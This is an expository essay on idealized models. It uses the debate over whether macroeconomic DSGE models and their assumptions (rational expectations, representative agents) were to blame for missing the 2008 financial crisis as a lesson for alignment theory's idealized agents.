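# Idealized models in alignment theory: lessons from macroeconomics after the 2008 financial crisis

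## What is an idealized model, and what did macroeconomists' models assume before 2008?

An idealized model is a simplified description of a system. Its makers accept that it is false in some respects because an accurate model would be too hard to solve. Macroeconomics and alignment theory both rely heavily on idealized models of decision-makers. Macroeconomists, who study whole economies, explain inflation and recessions by working out what far-sighted households and firms would do. Alignment theorists, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, reason about agents that always pick the best available act or that have unlimited computing power. The financial crisis of 2008 surprised most macroeconomists, and economists have argued ever since over how far the idealized agents in their models were the reason. Alignment theorists also need to know when a conclusion about an idealized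 agent holds for the real one, and how to tell before it fails.

An *idealization* is an assumption that modellers know is false of the real system but make anyway so that they can solve or understand the model. Many idealizations are harmless. An engineer who treats a steel beam as perfectly elastic can calculate quite accurately how far a floor will sag under a piano. The same formula can't predict when the beam will snap, because a perfectly elastic beam never snaps. A conclusion drawn inside a model or experiment has *external validity* if it holds for the real systems to which people apply it. The engineer's conclusion about sagging has external validity, but the conclusion that the beam will never snap does not. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a model is realistic without specifying the question it is meant to answer.

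The idealization that the two fields most obviously share is the *expected-utility maximizer*. This agent gives every outcome a number, its utility, and picks the act with the highest probability-weighted average:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an act, o is an outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes that act, U(o) is the outcome's utility, and Σ means the sum over all outcomes. Suppose an agent can take $100 for certain or flip a coin for $225 or nothing, and its utility is the square root of the money. The $100 has a utility of 10, and the coin flip has an expected utility of half of 15, or 7.5. The agent therefore takes the $100, even though the flip pays $112.50 on average.

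Whether a capable AI system must behave like this is a disputed matter in alignment theory. In macroeconomics it was, by 2008, the standard description of a household. Moll (2024), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, writes the household's goal as

E₀ Σ βᵗ U(cₜ, nₜ)

where cₜ is consumption at date t, nₜ is hours worked, β is a number a little below 1 that makes the future count for less than the present, and E₀ is the average over all possible futures as seen from today. The household chooses a plan for its whole life that makes this sum as large as possible.

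### Why economists wanted to start from individual choices

In the 1960s, forecasters used large systems of equations, with separate blocks for consumption, investment, wages and prices, and fitted them to past data. To judge a proposed policy, they changed the policy variable, kept the fitted equations the same, and calculated what the equations predicted.

In 1976 Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that this procedure could not work even in principle, an argument now called the Lucas critique. The fitted equations summarize how people behaved in the past, which depended partly on what they expected the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, and therefore behaviour, so Lucas wrote that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

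One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by implicitly treating each one as permanent. But a government fighting a recession wants the credit to be temporary, so that firms hurry to buy while it lasts. Lucas calculated the effect of a credit that stays off for five years on average and then on for one, with a cost of capital of 14 percent and depreciation of 15 percent a year. Switching it on raises the capital that firms want to hold by about 4.5 times as much as the permanent-credit calculation implies. Lucas thought the real ratio was probably somewhat smaller, since firms take time to adjust, but the wrong assumption about expectations still produces an error of several hundred percent.

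A more famous example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for inflation and employment to rise together. Forecasting models implied that a government could achieve permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas supposed instead that producers see the price of their own good immediately but learn the general price level only later. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each producer partly mistakes the rise for stronger demand for its own good and produces more. Several years of roughly steady policy will then produce a statistical relationship between inflation and output. But a government that permanently raises inflation to exploit this relationship gets no extra output, because producers come to expect the higher inflation.

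Lucas thought the old models' short-term forecasting record was good and likely to improve. But he argued that this record was no evidence that they could evaluate policy, because a model can forecast the next few quarters accurately and still be useless for predicting the effects of a policy that nobody has tried.

The remedy was to look for something underlying behaviour that does not change when policy does. The usual candidates are people's tastes and firms' technology. Given these, a modeller can work out how households and firms would behave under each policy by solving their choice problems. Models built this way have *microfoundations*. *On DSGE Models* (Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt, 2018) stresses that microfoundations are also useful in practice, because data on individual households and firms can help to choose between models that fit the national statistics equally well.

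However, Lucas's argument begins from the premise that people follow optimal decision rules, so modellers who accepted it replaced the false assumption that behaviour is fixed with the false assumption that it is optimal.

### Rational expectations

A household that plans ahead needs a forecast. Older models typically assumed *adaptive expectations*, meaning that people predict prices by a fixed formula from past prices. The alternative came from Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, and Moll retells Muth's own example, a market in which producers must decide how much to make one period before they sell. Measure everything as a deviation from its normal level:

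Demand: Dₜ = −b pₜ

Supply: Sₜ = g pₜᵉ + uₜ

Market clearing: Dₜ = Sₜ

Buyers respond to the actual price p, while producers respond to the price pᵉ they expected when deciding how much to produce. The term u is a supply shock such as the weather, and b and g measure how strongly buyers and producers respond to price. Setting demand equal to supply gives pₜ = −(g pₜᵉ + uₜ)/b, so the actual price depends on the expected one. If producers all expect a high price, they produce more and the actual price comes out low.

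Muth's *rational expectations* assumption is that producers' forecast equals the forecast the model implies. Taking the average of both sides and solving gives pₜᵉ = −E[uₜ]/(b + g), where E[uₜ] is the supply shock that producers expect.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference this makes. Let b be 2 and g be 1, and suppose farmers correctly foresee a drought that will cut supply by 3. With rational expectations, they expect a price 1 above normal and plant 1 unit extra, so supply falls by 2 and the market clears at the price they expected. Now suppose they instead expect last season's price, which was normal. They plant nothing extra, supply falls by 3, and the price rises by 1.5. The following season the weather is fine, but the farmers expect 1.5 again, plant too much, and the price drops to 0.75 below normal. The season after that, it is too high again. Anyone who noticed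 the pattern could make money from it. Robert Lucas and Edward Prescott, in a 1971 paper that Moll quotes, complained that forecasting errors of this kind were "persistent, costly to forecasters, and readily correctible".

Muth argued that if economic theory predicted prices better than firms did, an insider could profit by speculating on the difference or selling the forecasts. His claim did not require business owners' scratch work to resemble the model's equations, their forecasts to be perfect, or all of them to agree. He also worked only with averages in a single market. Lucas and Prescott extended the assumption to entire probability distributions, and other macroeconomists extended it to entire economies.

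Moll gives mostly practical reasons for the spread of this assumption. Expectations are hard to measure, but under this assumption economists don't have to measure them because they can derive them from the rest of the model. This made models "operational", meaning that economists could compute them, fit them to data, and get definite predictions about a change of policy.

The profit argument is persuasive for crops, because a bad forecasting rule costs money every year and people get many chances to improve it. It is much weaker for rare events. Christiano and colleagues, who defend these models, concede that it seems implausible to assume people know the probabilities of what happens in a full-blown crisis, which comes two or three times a century.

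### One household for everyone

Rational expectations are very hard to handle in a model unless all households are alike. In the simplest model that Moll describes, future wages depend on the economy's stock of capital and its productivity, so a household can forecast wages by forecasting those two numbers. When households differ in income and wealth, wages generally depend on how both are distributed across the whole population, and every household has to forecast that distribution. The standard solution was to assume a *representative agent*, one imagined household that stands for all of them.

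*Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman, 1992) argues that macroeconomists assumed a single consumer only partly for convenience. To compare an economy before and after a policy change, economists want it to have a single equilibrium and to return to that equilibrium when disturbed. Theorems from the 1970s by Hugo Sonnenschein, Gérard Debreu and Rolf Mantel had shown that sensible individual behavior does not guarantee this, because the total demand of many textbook consumers can follow almost any pattern. A single textbook consumer does have a unique and stable equilibrium, so by assuming one, macroeconomists got both properties without deriving them from the behavior of actual individuals.

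Kirman thought this unjustifiable, partly because a representative household can prefer situation A to situation B when every person it stands for prefers B, as Michael Jerison showed with a numerical example in 1984. Kirman also cites a study of rules that limit how much investors may borrow to buy shares. Such rules bind some investors and not others, so an imaginary investor who matched the whole market before the change no longer matches it afterwards. This is the problem Lucas raised, that a summary of behaviour stops holding when the policy changes, and microfoundations were supposed to prevent it. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, likewise found that a representative who inherits the structure of the population's preferences exists only under strong restrictions on what individuals are like.

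The defence of modelling a single household is that every model leaves things out. Galí (2018), in *The State of New Keynesian Economics*, points out that people differ in education, wealth, patience, appetite for risk and much else, and that no tractable model can include all of it. He says a single household is arguably a reasonable starting point for studying how total output responds to interest rates. But he also notes that if everyone is identical, nobody borrows from anybody else, so a modeller cannot study whether trouble with borrowing makes recessions worse.

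### The three-equation model

*Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) models combined these pieces. They are dynamic because they follow the economy through time, and stochastic because random shocks hit it. "General" means that the modeller solves all markets together, and an equilibrium is a state in which no agent gains by changing its own plan, given what the others do. *Building a Science of Economics for the Real World* (2010), a House Committee on Science and Technology briefing for a congressional hearing, described the agents in these models as immortal and more or less clairvoyant, since they know everything that could ever happen and how likely it is. That is a fair enough description of rational expectations. The briefing also said that the models assume away slow-moving prices and wages, which is too broad, because slow-moving prices are the defining feature of the New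 Keynesian version, the dominant framework in August 2007 by Galí's account.

In its basic form, the New Keynesian model has three equations:

Spending: yₜ = Eₜ[yₜ₊₁] − s (iₜ − Eₜ[πₜ₊₁] − rₜ)

Inflation: πₜ = β Eₜ[πₜ₊₁] + κ yₜ

Interest-rate rule: iₜ = φ₁ πₜ + φ₂ yₜ + vₜ

The symbol y is the output gap, the percentage by which output differs from the level it would reach if all prices could adjust freely. Inflation is π, and i is the interest rate the central bank sets. The natural interest rate, r, is the rate (after inflation) that would prevail if all prices could adjust freely. Eₜ[…] is the rational forecast, made at date t, of the quantity in brackets.

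The spending equation comes from the representative household's lifetime plan. If the interest rate minus expected inflation is above the natural rate, saving is attractive, so the household puts off spending. The number s measures how sensitive its spending is to this gap. In this basic model all output is consumption, so when the household spends less, output falls.

The inflation equation assumes that firms cannot change their prices whenever they like. In each period, only a random fraction of them can. A firm that may be stuck with its price for a while looks ahead when setting it, so current inflation depends on expected inflation, weighted by the same β as before. When output rises above its natural level, costs rise and firms charge more, and the slope κ measures how much more.

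The interest-rate rule is different in kind, since nobody derives it from a choice problem. It approximates how central banks in rich countries behave in normal times: they raise the rate when inflation or output is high, with strengths φ₁ and φ₂. The term v covers departures from habit. (Galí's rule uses output relative to trend. That equals the output gap as long as the natural level of output stays on trend, as it does in the example below.)

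Suppose that s is 1, κ is 0.1, φ₁ is 1.5, φ₂ is 0.5 and v is zero. These numbers are for illustration. All variables are deviations from trend, and interest and inflation are rates per quarter. Households suddenly become cautious and want to save, so the natural rate falls by 2 points for one quarter, and everyone knows that it will recover in the next. With these coefficients the central bank reacts strongly enough to inflation for the model to have a single stable equilibrium. Everyone therefore expects output and inflation to be back at trend next quarter, and both forecasts are zero. What remains is simple:

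- Spending: y = −(i + 2)
- Inflation: π = 0.1y
- Interest-rate rule: i = 1.5 × 0.1y + 0.5y = 0.65y

Putting the rule into the spending equation gives y = −0.65y − 2, so y = −2/1.65. Output falls by about 1.2 percent and inflation by about 0.12 points, while the central bank cuts its rate by about 0.8 points. One quarter later, the natural rate, output, inflation and the central bank's rate are all back to normal.

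This recession has no lasting effects once the shock has gone, because no equation contains a stock of debt, a damaged bank or an unfinished factory. The recession is also, in a sense, the central bank's fault, since output would not have fallen if the bank had cut its rate by the full 2 points.

Galí simulates a shock of the same size (the annual natural rate drops from 4 percent to minus 4 percent) lasting six periods, with a central bank that cannot push its rate below zero or make binding promises about the future. Output and inflation fall a long way and stay down until the shock ends. The economy then again returns to normal at once, so the modeller sets the length of the slump by choosing the length of the shock.

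Assuming forward-looking households also implies that, if prices are completely rigid, a temporary rise in the interest rate 100 years from now, announced today, lowers output today by as much as the same rise taking effect immediately. Nobody thinks real households behave this way, and economists call the result the forward guidance puzzle. It follows from the spending equation, in which each period's output gap counts in full towards the previous period's.

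### What the equations cannot express

The model has one interest rate, and the household can borrow or save at that rate as much as its lifetime income allows. The model has no banks and no variable that could represent their losses. Nobody defaults, so lenders never charge extra for that risk. Because there is only one household, the model cannot show a fall in house prices hurting people deep in debt more than people with savings. The equations cannot generate a banking crisis, so a modeller who wants to study one has to insert its effects from outside, for example as a fall in the natural rate.

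The three equations cannot generate a run either, and adding a variable for banks would not be enough to change that. The equations are linear, so doubling the shock doubles the response. Runs have thresholds, which means a modest fall in asset values can make possible a collapse that was impossible before. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with made-up balance sheets for lenders that fund long-term assets with short-term debt. At first the lenders have assets of 120 and debts of 100, and even in a panic they could sell the assets for more than they owe, so no creditor has a reason to run. Then asset values fall to 110. The lenders are still solvent, but a forced sale would now bring in only 95. If each creditor expects the others to pull out, it makes sense to pull out too, and the system can collapse.

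Before the crisis, researchers generally solved larger DSGE models, too, by linear approximation around a normal state. Christiano and colleagues justify this much as an engineer might justify treating a beam as elastic. They say the approximation was very accurate for shocks of the size seen since the Second World War, and computers could not handle large nonlinear versions.

### The models that central banks used

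No central bank set policy using the basic three-equation model. The model that Christiano, Eichenbaum and Charles Evans published in 2005 kept its core and added features until it matched what seems to happen in the data after a surprise cut in interest rates, when spending and output rise slowly, peak and then fade. In the basic model, they jump at once. The larger model gives households habits, which make them raise consumption gradually, and makes it costly to change the pace of investment. Wages are sticky as well as prices, and firms can vary how hard they work their machinery. In a later estimate of a variant, firms change their prices every 2.3 quarters on average, and households change their wages about once a year.

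Frank Smets and Raf Wouters built on that core in models from 2003 and 2007, which they estimated with Bayesian statistics. In a history of DSGE modelling, Cahn, Feve and Matheron treat these models' success in fitting the data as the turning point after which central banks adopted the approach. The European Central Bank had the New Area-Wide Model, the Federal Reserve had SIGMA and the Bank of Canada had ToTEM.

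These models are far richer than three equations, but economists added detail where postwar data seemed to require it, which was mostly outside finance. The 2005 model still has a representative household, and its assumptions ensure that borrowing limits never bind. Models that included credit problems existed by the late 1990s but were not central to the field.

It is less clear how much these models influenced actual decisions. According to the congressional briefing, Michael Woodford said in 2008 that Canada and New Zealand routinely used such models in deliberating on policy, but Gregory Mankiw, a former chairman of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, had written two years earlier that three decades of macroeconomic research had made little difference to practical policy analysis. The Federal Reserve's main policy model, FRB/US, predated the spread of DSGE models but had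 incorporated some of the same assumptions. *DSGE Models Used by Policymakers* (Yagihashi 2020) counts 84 DSGE models at 58 policy institutions, but many of them date from after the crisis or have had a major update since, so the count does not settle the question. The models' influence matters to the dispute over blame because they could hardly have misled policymakers who ignored them.

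## Were the models to blame for missing the financial crisis?

After the crisis, critics made four accusations against macroeconomists, often together: their models had not predicted the crisis, the models could not have represented one, research on the models had crowded out other kinds of macroeconomics, and the models had misled policymakers. These accusations are worth separating because a good answer to one often does not answer another.

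### Prediction

The best-known attack came from Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate and newspaper columnist. In *How Did Economists Get It So Wrong?* (2009), he argued that economists "mistook beauty, clad in impressive-looking mathematics, for truth". As late as 2003, Robert Lucas had told the American Economic Association that economists had solved the central problem of preventing depressions.

Two economists at the University of Chicago replied that the *efficient-market hypothesis* implies that nobody can forecast a crash. The hypothesis holds that the price of an asset already reflects all the relevant information that is generally available. *In defence of the dismal science* (Lucas, 2009) imagines an economist with a formula that reliably forecasts crises a week in advance. Investors would learn of it and sell immediately, so prices would fall a week earlier and the formula would stop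 working. *How did Paul Krugman get it so Wrong?* (Cochrane, 2009) calls the claim that nobody can tell where markets are going probably the best-tested proposition in the social sciences. Cochrane therefore thought it made no sense to criticize people who believed this claim for missing the crash.

Queen Elizabeth had asked economists why no one saw the crisis coming. The British economist John Kay wrote that "a wise sovereign will seek counsel elsewhere" when faced with an answer like Lucas's.

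Lucas's argument is sound but limited. Cochrane also made a fair point in reply to Krugman, who had praised Robert Shiller for saying for years that house prices might fall. Cochrane argued that trusting whoever got the last crash right is a poor method, since many people had trusted the Federal Reserve's Alan Greenspan for the same reason. Even Caballero (2010), a harsh critic of DSGE models, agreed, remarking in *Macroeconomics after the Crisis* that people who claim to have foreseen a crisis never mention how many others they foresaw that didn't happen.

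However, the argument only rules out a public formula for predicting when prices will fall. People could still discover that lenders have borrowed so much that a modest loss would ruin them. A 2015 model of runs by Mark Gertler and Nobuhiro Kiyotaki, which Christiano and colleagues illustrated with made-up balance sheets, shows the difference. In this model, the probability of a run is proportional to what creditors would lose in one, so a run that would cost them 10 is twice as likely as one that would cost them 5. Nobody in the model knows whether a run will come next month, but anyone who can see the balance sheets can tell when one is becoming more likely.

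Krugman called the failure to predict the crisis the least of the field's problems. He thought it much worse that economists were blind to the possibility of a catastrophe. The Belfer Center's *Why Did Economists Get It So Wrong?* makes the same distinction, saying that economists don't claim to be able to time recessions, but that most macroeconomists had not even seen a severe one as a looming danger.

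The defenders largely concede this point. Christiano and colleagues agree that the models did not signal the economy's growing vulnerability, but add that almost everyone else missed it too. US house prices had risen by a factor of about 2.5 between 1991 and 2006, and *shadow banks* had invested heavily in mortgage-backed securities. These were lenders that funded long-term assets with short-term debt but had neither deposit insurance nor a clear promise of help from the Federal Reserve. Few academics, regulators or bankers had noticed how large this sector had become. The models are still partly to blame for that, because people tend to collect figures on the things that matter in their models.

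Lucas also argued that acting early would have been unwise. He said the Federal Reserve's leaders knew in 2007 that a crisis was possible, but that taking emergency measures on the scale of 2008 would have been like swerving off the road because an oncoming driver might swerve into your lane. This is a reasonable argument against early emergency measures, but policymakers can also take precautions that limit the damage if a crisis comes. Caballero, who considers severe crises essentially unpredictable, still says that high leverage and heavy reliance on short-term debt are known sources of fragility and may justify intervention.

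### Representing a crisis

In July 2010 a subcommittee of the House Committee on Science and Technology held a hearing on whether macroeconomic theory was useful for policy and whether the government should fund alternatives. One of the five witnesses was Robert Solow of MIT, a self-described mainstream economist who had developed much of the theory of economic growth.

Solow (2010), in his *Prepared Statement*, told the subcommittee that DSGE models did not pass the smell test. They treat the whole economy as one consistent person carrying out a rational long-term plan, which leaves out conflicts of interest, incompatible expectations and deception. They also leave out unemployment that is pure waste, where people are willing to work at the going wage but a market failure prevents anyone from hiring them. The modeller has to describe unemployment as in some way a choice. And if the economy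 is already doing the best it can, government can only make things worse, so the models had "nothing useful to say about anti-recession policy".

Solow's last step applies to the *real business cycle* models of the 1980s, in which recessions are an efficient response to changes in technology. It doesn't apply to the New Keynesian models that central banks adopted later. In the three-equation model, a central bank that cuts interest rates too little causes an avoidable recession.

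Solow's opponent at the hearing was V. V. Chari of the University of Minnesota. Chari (2010), in *Testimony before the Committee on Science and Technology*, listed seven common criticisms of the models and called them all false. He answered the criticism that the models ignored finance by pointing to Ben Bernanke, by then chairman of the Federal Reserve, who had made his academic name by putting credit problems into them. He answered the criticism that they ignored unemployment by pointing to the standard model of the labour market, which exists to explain it. He also rejected the claim that the models implied governments should do nothing. About 50 papers at a large conference that month had dealt with policy, and none had concluded that the government should simply get out of the way. Economists who studied other countries had also been modelling financial crises for years.

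The better-informed critics already knew that such models existed. Krugman named the work of Bernanke and Gertler on collateral, and of Kiyotaki and John Moore on self-reinforcing falls in asset prices, as exceptions to the complaint. The complaint was about the standard models that economists taught and central banks used. The most damaging evidence against those models comes from Lucas, who wrote in 2004 that they "don't let us think about" the American experience of the 1930s, or about financial crises in Asia and Latin America.

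Joseph Stiglitz had the same argument years later with Christiano and colleagues. In *Where modern macroeconomics went wrong*, Stiglitz (2018) argues that a macroeconomic model should be judged by whether it helps people understand deep downturns, since it matters little to anyone whether the economy grows by 3.1 or 3.2 percent next year. He thinks DSGE models fail this test because they don't explain where the shock comes from, why the economy amplifies it, or why the slump lasts. He attributes much of this failure to how the models treat credit. In the crisis banks could not get funds, which can't happen in a model where anyone can borrow at the going interest rate.

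Christiano and colleagues, responding to an earlier draft, called these criticisms uninformed. They list pre-crisis models with credit-market problems, with banks, with house prices that limit borrowing, and with households that can't borrow at all. The list refutes the claim that DSGE models had no financial frictions (limits on borrowing and lending that can amplify a downturn). But Stiglitz also says a model must explain how a moderate shock can have enormous consequences, and on this point they cite only models from after the crisis. Citing those models is a fair answer to the claim that DSGE models can never explain this, but it doesn't defend the models economists had in 2007.

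Christiano and colleagues give two reasons why finance had stayed out of the standard models, even though economists knew how to include it. First, recessions in the United States and Western Europe since the Second World War seemed to have little to do with financial trouble. The American savings and loan crisis stayed local, and neither the stock market crash of 1987 nor the end of the technology bubble in 2001 did much damage to the wider economy. Second, when modellers did add financial frictions, their results changed little. In the most influential model of this kind, by Bernanke, Gertler and Simon Gilchrist, credit problems made the economy's response to shocks only modestly larger. Narayana Kocherlakota found in 2000 that borrowing limits of the Kiyotaki-Moore type had negligible effects. A later comparison found that adding either sort of friction barely improved a standard model's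 fit to the data.

This was a sensible way to choose which details to include, but it failed because the modellers relied on data from a calm period. The parts of a model that matter in a crisis make little difference in calm times, so they looked unnecessary. Other data were available. Krugman pointed out that much of Asia had a terrible financial crisis in 1997 and 1998, and that Argentina had a slump as deep as a depression in 2002. Chari conceded the point and told the subcommittee that models of the US economy should also be consistent with what has happened in other countries.

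Chari gave another reason that points in a surprising direction. In 1979 John Kareken and Neil Wallace had shown that if creditors expect the government to rescue a bank, they have little reason to charge it more for taking risks, and its shareholders then want its managers to gamble. According to Chari, many distinguished economists dismissed this argument because they doubted that investors paid so much attention to the prospect of a bailout. Chari concluded that financial markets had turned out to be far smarter than economists believed. Krugman looked at the same crisis and concluded that economists had ignored the limits of human rationality. So the crisis showed that something was wrong with the models, but it didn't show which idealization was responsible, and each side could blame the one it already disliked. (Chari also blamed a shortage of money, noting that the National Science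 Foundation spent only $27 million a year on economics, and admitted that this might look like special pleading.)

This is the best supported of the four accusations. The standard models of 2007 could not represent a banking crisis, as their defenders mostly admit. Chari's counterexamples make the omission harder to excuse, because they show that economists already had the components those models lacked.

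### Crowding out other methods

If the pieces existed, the fault may lie with how economists divided their attention. At the 2010 hearing, Colander (2010), in *Written Testimony of David Colander*, told the old joke about the economist who looks for lost keys under a lamppost because that is where the light is. He thought it sensible for researchers to start with models they could solve, but objected that nearly all of them worked on the same solvable version of the DSGE model and let policymakers believe it held the answers. He argued that if more of them had explored models with several possible equilibria, or with people who can't assign probabilities to events, they would have learned that almost anything can happen in an economy and could have told governments to prepare for it.

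Colander blamed research funding. Macroeconomists had told him over drinks that they all worked on DSGE models because that was what the National Science Foundation and other funders wanted. Such conversations are fairly weak evidence for a claim about an entire profession. Colander suggested that the foundation add dissenting economists, and people from other fields such as physics, to its review panels.

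Caballero gives a more precise account, dividing macroeconomics into a core and a periphery. The core consists of DSGE models, both real business cycle and New Keynesian. The periphery is work on particular mechanisms, such as bubbles, panics, fire sales and sudden shortages of collateral, and mostly doesn't try to quantify the whole economy. Caballero says the periphery provided the ideas that explained the crisis and the basis for the policies that contained it. Meanwhile, he says, economists working on the core were fine-tuning a model of an imaginary world and had begun to confuse the precision they had achieved "about its own world" with precision about the real one.

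Caballero gives the example of a number in DSGE models that measures how readily the representative household shifts its spending over time in response to interest rates. Economists estimate it from data on individual households. But much of the world's saving depends on the decisions of Chinese officials and Gulf monarchs, and a family's choices seem to have little to do with theirs. The usual reply is that the economy behaves as if one household made the decisions. Caballero asks why, in that case, economists should call these microfoundations at all.

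The angriest version of the complaint came from Paul Romer, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2018. In a 2016 paper excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, Romer wrote that macroeconomics had "gone backwards" for more than three decades. He argued that economists had become no better at *identification*, which means working out from data what causes what, but had hidden the problem inside more complicated models. Those models, he said, explained booms and slumps by imaginary forces that no person's actions could influence. According to Bruegel's *The history of the macroeconomic divide*, Romer thinks this happened because Lucas and his supporters stopped engaging with outsiders soon after their famous critique, and loyalty then prevented criticism from inside the group.

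Kocherlakota (2016), by then a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, agreed in *Thoughts on "The Trouble with Macroeconomics"* that many essential features of the models, including rational expectations, came from theoretical introspection thirty or forty years earlier and had little basis in evidence. But Kocherlakota thought it extremely misleading to blame a few leaders, because several research programmes had flourished without support from Lucas, Thomas Sargent and Edward Prescott, and sometimes against their opposition. Kocherlakota also argued that the mainstream had ignored some of the directions those three took in their own work.

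Kocherlakota attributes this to macroeconomists' view of research as asking a question and getting a fairly precise answer. They therefore prize "machines", models that many scholars can use to answer many questions, such as the three-equation model. Finding out how people actually form expectations or how financial institutions work is messy and doesn't produce a machine. Kocherlakota warned younger colleagues that models with many different households would not solve this problem, because researchers still have to decide how those households think and interact, and they have more incentive to guess than to find out.

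This explanation seems more plausible than Romer's because it doesn't require Lucas's admirers to have conspired, and it also explains why people who disliked Lucas's politics used his methods. But nobody in this debate has measured the effect.

Defenders of the models replied, in part, that the accusation was out of date. Cochrane said that macroeconomists had spent thirty years doing little except adding flaws and frictions to their models. He thought that progress was slow because the mathematics was so hard, and that economics needed more mathematics. Chari argued that DSGE modelling excludes almost nothing, because it only requires that the national accounts add up and that the modeller state clearly how people decide and what constrains them. He also argued that it imposes discipline. He said he could explain pretty much anything if he were free to make up rules of behaviour, but that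 such explanations would lead to wrong advice.

The point about discipline is a good one. But Chari also told Congress that there was "no other game in town", and Christiano and colleagues end their defence by saying that there is no credible alternative. Both statements support critics who believe that one method has crowded out the rest. However, economists in what Caballero calls the periphery had studied runs and panics at leading universities all along, and MIT devoted a quarter of its first-year doctoral course in macroeconomics to crises. Very little of that work reached the models that produced numbers for central banks.

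### Misleading policymakers

Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, is usually the main example in this debate. In October 2008, he admitted to a congressional committee that he had found a flaw in the model of how the world works and had been partly wrong not to regulate some derivatives (Hawaiʻi Public Radio, 2008).

But people have misread the word "model" in this confession. MPR News' *Greenspan warns unemployment will rise further* (2008) reports that Greenspan was shocked that lending institutions had not done a good job of protecting their own shareholders. The standard DSGE models could not address this because they did not include lending institutions. In fact, Kareken and Wallace's argument about bailouts gave any economist who took rational self-interest seriously grounds for doubting Greenspan's belief that lenders would protect their shareholders.

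The briefing for the 2010 hearing traces Greenspan's outlook to the efficient-market hypothesis, which relies on rational expectations, as the macroeconomic models do. This is true, and the shared assumption may well have made everyone too comfortable. But Cochrane correctly points out that efficient markets needn't be stable. Greenspan's confidence that lenders would look after themselves went well beyond what the hypothesis implies.

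Jean-Claude Trichet, president of the European Central Bank during the crisis, made a different complaint in a November 2010 speech. He said that the available models had been of limited help and that policymakers had felt abandoned by their conventional tools. This is better evidence that the models could not represent a crisis than that they misled central banks, since a policymaker who finds a tool useless is not following it. People often quote the speech in support of the second claim.

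Cochrane argued that the models were not to blame because few people in Washington took any notice of modern macroeconomic research. The Federal Reserve and other agencies, he said, still forecast output by adding up spending by consumers, investors and government. If bad ideas had caused bad policy, they were the simple Keynesian ideas that Krugman liked. Mankiw had made much the same observation before the crisis, but he took it as prima facie evidence that the research was of little practical use, so Cochrane's defence clears the models of harm only by suggesting that policymakers had no use for them.

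Cochrane's account is also hard to reconcile with what other defenders say. Christiano and colleagues report that Federal Reserve staff use DSGE models, among others, to simulate risks and policy options before each meeting on interest rates, and that policymakers have "voted with their collective feet". They were writing nine years after Cochrane, so both accounts could be true if central banks came to rely on the models more after the crisis. But defenders cannot credit the same models with guiding policy and also excuse them because nobody read them.

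In one well-documented case, a model's results were falsely reassuring. In the summer of 2007, Frederic Mishkin, a governor of the Federal Reserve, presented reassuring simulations of a housing downturn from FRB/US, which is related to the DSGE models but is not one of them. Lucas defends the simulations as a reasonable forecast of what would happen if no crisis occurred, and they were. But when a model cannot produce a crisis, every simulation from it is conditional on there being no crisis, whether or not anyone says so. The figures are the same with or without that warning, and the warning is easily lost before a decision is made.

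Colander gives an example of advice that would have done harm. In 2006 Chari and Patrick Kehoe wrote that discretion in policymaking "has only costs and no benefits", so society should commit its policymakers to a rule if it could. The United States had not taken this advice. If it had adopted a monetary rule that made no provision for a financial collapse, the Federal Reserve could not have improvised as it did in 2008, when banks' reserves rose from about $50 billion to about $800 billion between September and the end of the year. Chari and Kehoe did allow exceptions for unforeseen events, but Colander objects that they gave no method for recognizing one.

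The models are a weak explanation for the crisis. The most important decisions before 2008 were about regulating mortgages, derivatives and shadow banks, and nobody has shown that a DSGE model determined any of them. A more defensible claim is that the models encouraged complacency. Caballero worried about the future as much as the past, because false precision makes it seem that a small adjustment to the usual policies will prevent the next crisis, which leaves the economy exposed to whatever is new about it.

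### Where the argument settled

Most of the participants who wanted to keep DSGE models ended up somewhere near Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund who in 2008 had pronounced the state of macroeconomics good. Blanchard (2018), in *On the future of macroeconomic models*, holds that current DSGE models are flawed but have the right foundations, so economists should improve them rather than discard them. They should also stop expecting one model to do every job. Blanchard distinguishes five kinds:

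- Foundational models make a deep theoretical point.
- Core models give researchers a common framework for discussion. This is where DSGE models belong.
- Policy models have to fit the data well enough to estimate what a particular measure would do.
- Toy models are small enough to think with.
- Forecasting models only have to forecast.

Each kind of model can inform the others, but Blanchard thinks that trying to merge them all into one has been counterproductive. A toy model can be useful even if it is wildly unrealistic, while a policy model with the same faults would be dangerous. Under this scheme, a model needs external validity only for its purpose, which answers much of the criticism. The scheme also implies that some of the criticism is right, because the pre-crisis models were prized for combining theory, policy analysis and forecasting in a single framework.

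Caballero would keep even less. He considers the simplest model a useful benchmark, but thinks economists should stop adding banks, bubbles and panics to it one at a time. Each addition makes the economy harder to understand, and the assumption of rational expectations requires the people in the model to understand all of it. Stiglitz likewise compares the additions to Ptolemy's astronomy, and argues that the model's foundations are wrong.

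Anton Korinek, whom Stiglitz quotes at length, criticizes how economists judge models. They often compare a model with the data on a few statistics, mainly variances and correlations, and Korinek sees no strong scientific reason for choosing those. The choice is particularly bad for studying crises. In one hypothetical economy, output is always either 1 percent above trend or 1 percent below it, equally often. In another, output is exactly on trend in 99 years out of 100 and 10 percent below it in the other. The variance is 1 in the first economy and 0.99 in the second, so a modeller who checks only the variance can't distinguish constant mild fluctuations from a rare catastrophe. Korinek adds that a good model of crises may well fail the usual tests, because it describes a different kind of event. Economists also often remove long-run trends from the data before making the comparison, which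 may also remove the lasting damage that crises do to growth.

Christiano and colleagues reply that most modern work does not remove trends in the way Korinek describes, and that the rest of his criticism amounts to calling standard statistical methods unscientific. The reply is partly convincing, because methods that use everything the model implies about the data leave less room for picking favourable statistics. But Christiano and colleagues estimate their own example model by matching its response to a surprise change in interest rates, which still involves choosing what to match. Statistical methods also cannot find evidence about banking crises in a sample that contains hardly any crises.

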